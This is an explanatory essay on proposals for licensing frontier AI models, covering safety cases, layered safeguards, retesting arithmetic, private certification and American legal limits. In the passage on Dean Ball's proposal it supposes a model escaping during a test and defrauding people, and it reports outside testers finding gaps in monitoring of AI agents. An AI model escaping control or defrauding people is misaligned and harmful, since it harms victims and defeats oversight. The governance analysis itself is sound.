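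After release, the license allows only the uses it lists. The company has to keep testing the model as new tools make it more capable, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. If the company fails an inspection, the agency can fine it, or suspend or withdraw the license.

*Certified Safe* discusses 13 obstacles to this scheme and rates five as serious enough to defeat it unless much more research is done. Two of the five, writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them, concern the decision to release a model. The paper doesn't offer its own list, so the procedure is much more developed than the standard it would apply.

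### Conditions for a license

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the conditions among three possible licenses. For example, Microsoft might need one for a data center, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it.

Security is the condition a regulator could enforce soonest. Smith suggests limits on who can access the model, programs to detect disloyal staff and protections built into the hardware. *Certified Safe* would grade data centers by the strongest attacker they could resist, but it cites research by the think tank RAND suggesting that even large investments might not keep out the most capable governments. If so, a license that demanded complete protection would be impossible to obtain, and the regulator would have to decide how much risk of theft to accept.

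Both proposals require tests during training, before release and afterward. Smith adds that companies should monitor what users ask and what the model answers, because some dangers will appear only in use. Incident reports also help reveal these dangers, and making them a license condition lets the regulator punish a company that hides an incident.

Whistleblower protection matters most for violations that inspectors are unlikely to detect. After an approved training run, a company could copy the model and secretly use it to help its own engineers. The regulator might never notice, but some employees would. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and an employee revealed this to regulators in August 2015 against supervisors' instructions. One case doesn't show how often employees come forward, but forbidding license holders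 to silence or punish those who do would impose little burden.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have used a standard notation to write safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

Suppose a company claims that releasing its model won't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. It might argue that the model lacks the knowledge, and offer tests in which experts tried hard to draw that knowledge out. If the model does have the knowledge, the company needs other claims, for example that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a separate filter blocks dangerous answers the model still gives, and that thieves can't steal the model and remove both safeguards. A reviewer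 can then look for the weakest claim.

The safeguards' combined strength depends on whether they fail on the same requests. If the model and the filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and their failures are unrelated, the two together miss 1 in 10,000. If the same trick gets past both, they still miss 1 in 100. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would understate the danger a hundredfold in the second case.

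In some fields, regulators can require a numerical estimate of risk. American rules for commercial space launches, for example, limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001 per launch. *Certified Safe* expresses doubt that anyone can calculate a comparable figure for most AI risks. A safety case requires a company to state its assumptions where others can challenge them, though it can't rule out a danger that nobody thought of.

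### Detailed rules or broad principles?

A regulator could set a detailed rule, such as requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol, or a broad principle, such as requiring that their systems be "safe and secure". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Detailed rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. A regulator can also choose something in between, and can make some requirements more specific than others.

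"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside organizations watch closely how companies apply them, and adding rules as knowledge grows. The risks are changing quickly and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule written today could easily require the wrong thing. The paper argues that developers are best placed to invent better practices but need oversight because their incentives differ from the public's.

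Schuett and colleagues' most debatable assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. An agency that can't say what adequate testing looks like will struggle to tell a company full of experts that its testing is inadequate, even though it is often easier to find flaws in a plan than to write one. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong, and that some requirements could be rules from the beginning. Security seems the best candidate for such rules.

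Aviation has a good method for turning principles into rules. The regulator publishes circulars that describe how an applicant can show that it meets a requirement. Once an AI agency had accepted similar evidence from several companies, it could publish the same kind of guidance, and later applicants would have to guess less about what to submit.

### What happens when the test is imperfect?

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator therefore refuses 17 models, 9 of them safe, and licenses 83, 2 of them dangerous. Dangerous models make up 10% of those submitted but only 2.4% of those licensed. However, more than half of the refusals are mistakes, and in practice nobody would know which ones.

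Companies will want the right to appeal, and cautious officials will want to test again before approving anything. The table shows the average results if each extra test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to those of the other tests.

| Policy | Safe models refused | Dangerous models licensed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 2 |
| A model that fails gets one more try | 0.9 | 3.6 |
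| A model that fails gets two more tries | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Every model must pass two tests | 17.1 | 0.4 |

Compared with a single test, allowing one retry licenses 8.1 more safe models and 1.6 more dangerous ones. Requiring two passes licenses 8.1 fewer safe models and 1.6 fewer dangerous ones. The choice therefore depends on whether licensing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as refusing a safe one (8.1 / 1.6 ≈ 5). If the danger is a catastrophe, licensing a dangerous model is surely much worse than that, so the regulator should use its extra tests on models that passed.

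That is no reason to abolish appeals, because an appeal that requires the company to identify an error in the test or fix the model adds information that repeating the test doesn't. Retesting also helps less when both tests miss the same problems, because a dangerous model that passed one will probably pass the other.

Deadlines raise a similar problem. Suppose the regulator runs out of time with 20 of the 100 models untested, and 2 of those 20 are dangerous. If the regulator must approve untested models automatically, 3.6 dangerous models get licenses on average. If it must refuse them, only 1.6 do, but it turns away about 25 safe models instead of 9. Automatic approval also gives companies a reason to submit unfavorable evidence late. The regulator could limit the damage by allowing release to a few vetted customers while it finished the review.

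Refusals are harder to defend when dangerous models are rarer. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same test would lead to about 11 refusals, about 10 of them for safe models.

### Who should judge?

A government agency can legally demand access, handle classified tests and refuse permission without losing a customer. Smith considers the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, and the Energy Department, which has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would take longer to set up. Any of these agencies would need its own experts in machine learning and security, enough computing power to run experiments, and the authority to act quickly.

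A licensing agency would probably find it harder to hire staff than to get enough money, because most of the people who understand frontier models work in industry or at universities. The Food and Drug Administration had $4.6 billion in its 2024 budget for the safety of medical products, partly covered by companies' fees, but it oversees about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. An agency overseeing a dozen developers would need far less.

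Dean Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer that joined one and met its standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused with its models. It could still be sued for its own failures, such as letting a model escape during a test and defraud people. This is certification rather than licensing, because a developer could choose not to join and still release its models.

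Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to control misuse of something as general as intelligence. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a telephone. By most estimates, only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits in America reaches the victims. Competition among certifiers would let the public see which methods worked.

Protection from lawsuits is least attractive to the developers who may most need supervision. A company with $50 million couldn't pay for $10 billion of damage anyway, so protection from a $10 billion lawsuit is worth little to it, and it may not seek certification. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also become lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would need officials who can recheck the certifiers' work, so the government would still have to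 hire some experts. If lawmakers made certification compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside verifiers partly would, developers couldn't opt out, but certifiers would still have a reason to be lenient.

The third option is for companies to assess their own models and for auditors to check their methods. The company's staff know the model best and can start testing immediately, but they work for an employer that wants to release it. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed up tests to meet a launch date. An audit can correct for this pressure only if the auditor has enough access. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers with deep access to OpenAI had found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

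Companies could produce the evidence and private testers could repeat some of the tests, while an agency kept the power to refuse a license. Splitting the work this way would reduce the number of experts the government had to hire, though the agency would still need enough of them to recognize a bad report.

### What would American law allow?

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an agency could license frontier developers. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models in general. Congress could leave the details to an agency, but it would have to make clear that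 the agency may restrict a model's release.

The agency's rules might then be too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Together these can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Asking ten or more companies the same questions requires a separate approval, and the steps Mark and Scher list for it add up to 268 days.

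They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this. An exemption would make flaws in the rules harder to find. Public comments on the 2022 chip export controls exposed loopholes that officials tried to close a year later. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect at once and expire unless the agency confirmed them after hearing comments.

Free speech is the least settled issue. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads. It probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. If a license restricted those algorithms or that text, the government would probably have to justify each refusal in court.

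This reverses the usual burden of proof for a license. The agency could manage that if it only had to show that a company missed a published requirement, such as keeping unauthorized staff away from the model's parameters, but it would find it much harder to defend its view that a model isn't "safe". Broad principles would also be easier to challenge, because courts expect clear standards for restricting speech. American courts may therefore push a licensing system toward detailed rules sooner than Schuett and colleagues would like.

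Rules aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, might have to pass a stricter test, under which the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn restriction. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the same reasoning to help a rule against biological weapons more than a rule based on the fear of losing control of AI, because some judges may find that fear too abstract.

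Due process protects companies that already hold a license. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. An AI company would probably also be entitled to a hearing before it lost its license. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward, as the Court has allowed when officials seize spoiled food.

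A company applying for a new license has a weaker claim to it than a company that already holds one. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that licenses expire unless the company renews them, whereas *Certified Safe* says regular renewal is unnecessary. Expiry would let the regulator reconsider an old model without having to prove wrongdoing by the company. But a hospital or bank that had built its systems on the model couldn't be sure of being able to use it after the license expired.
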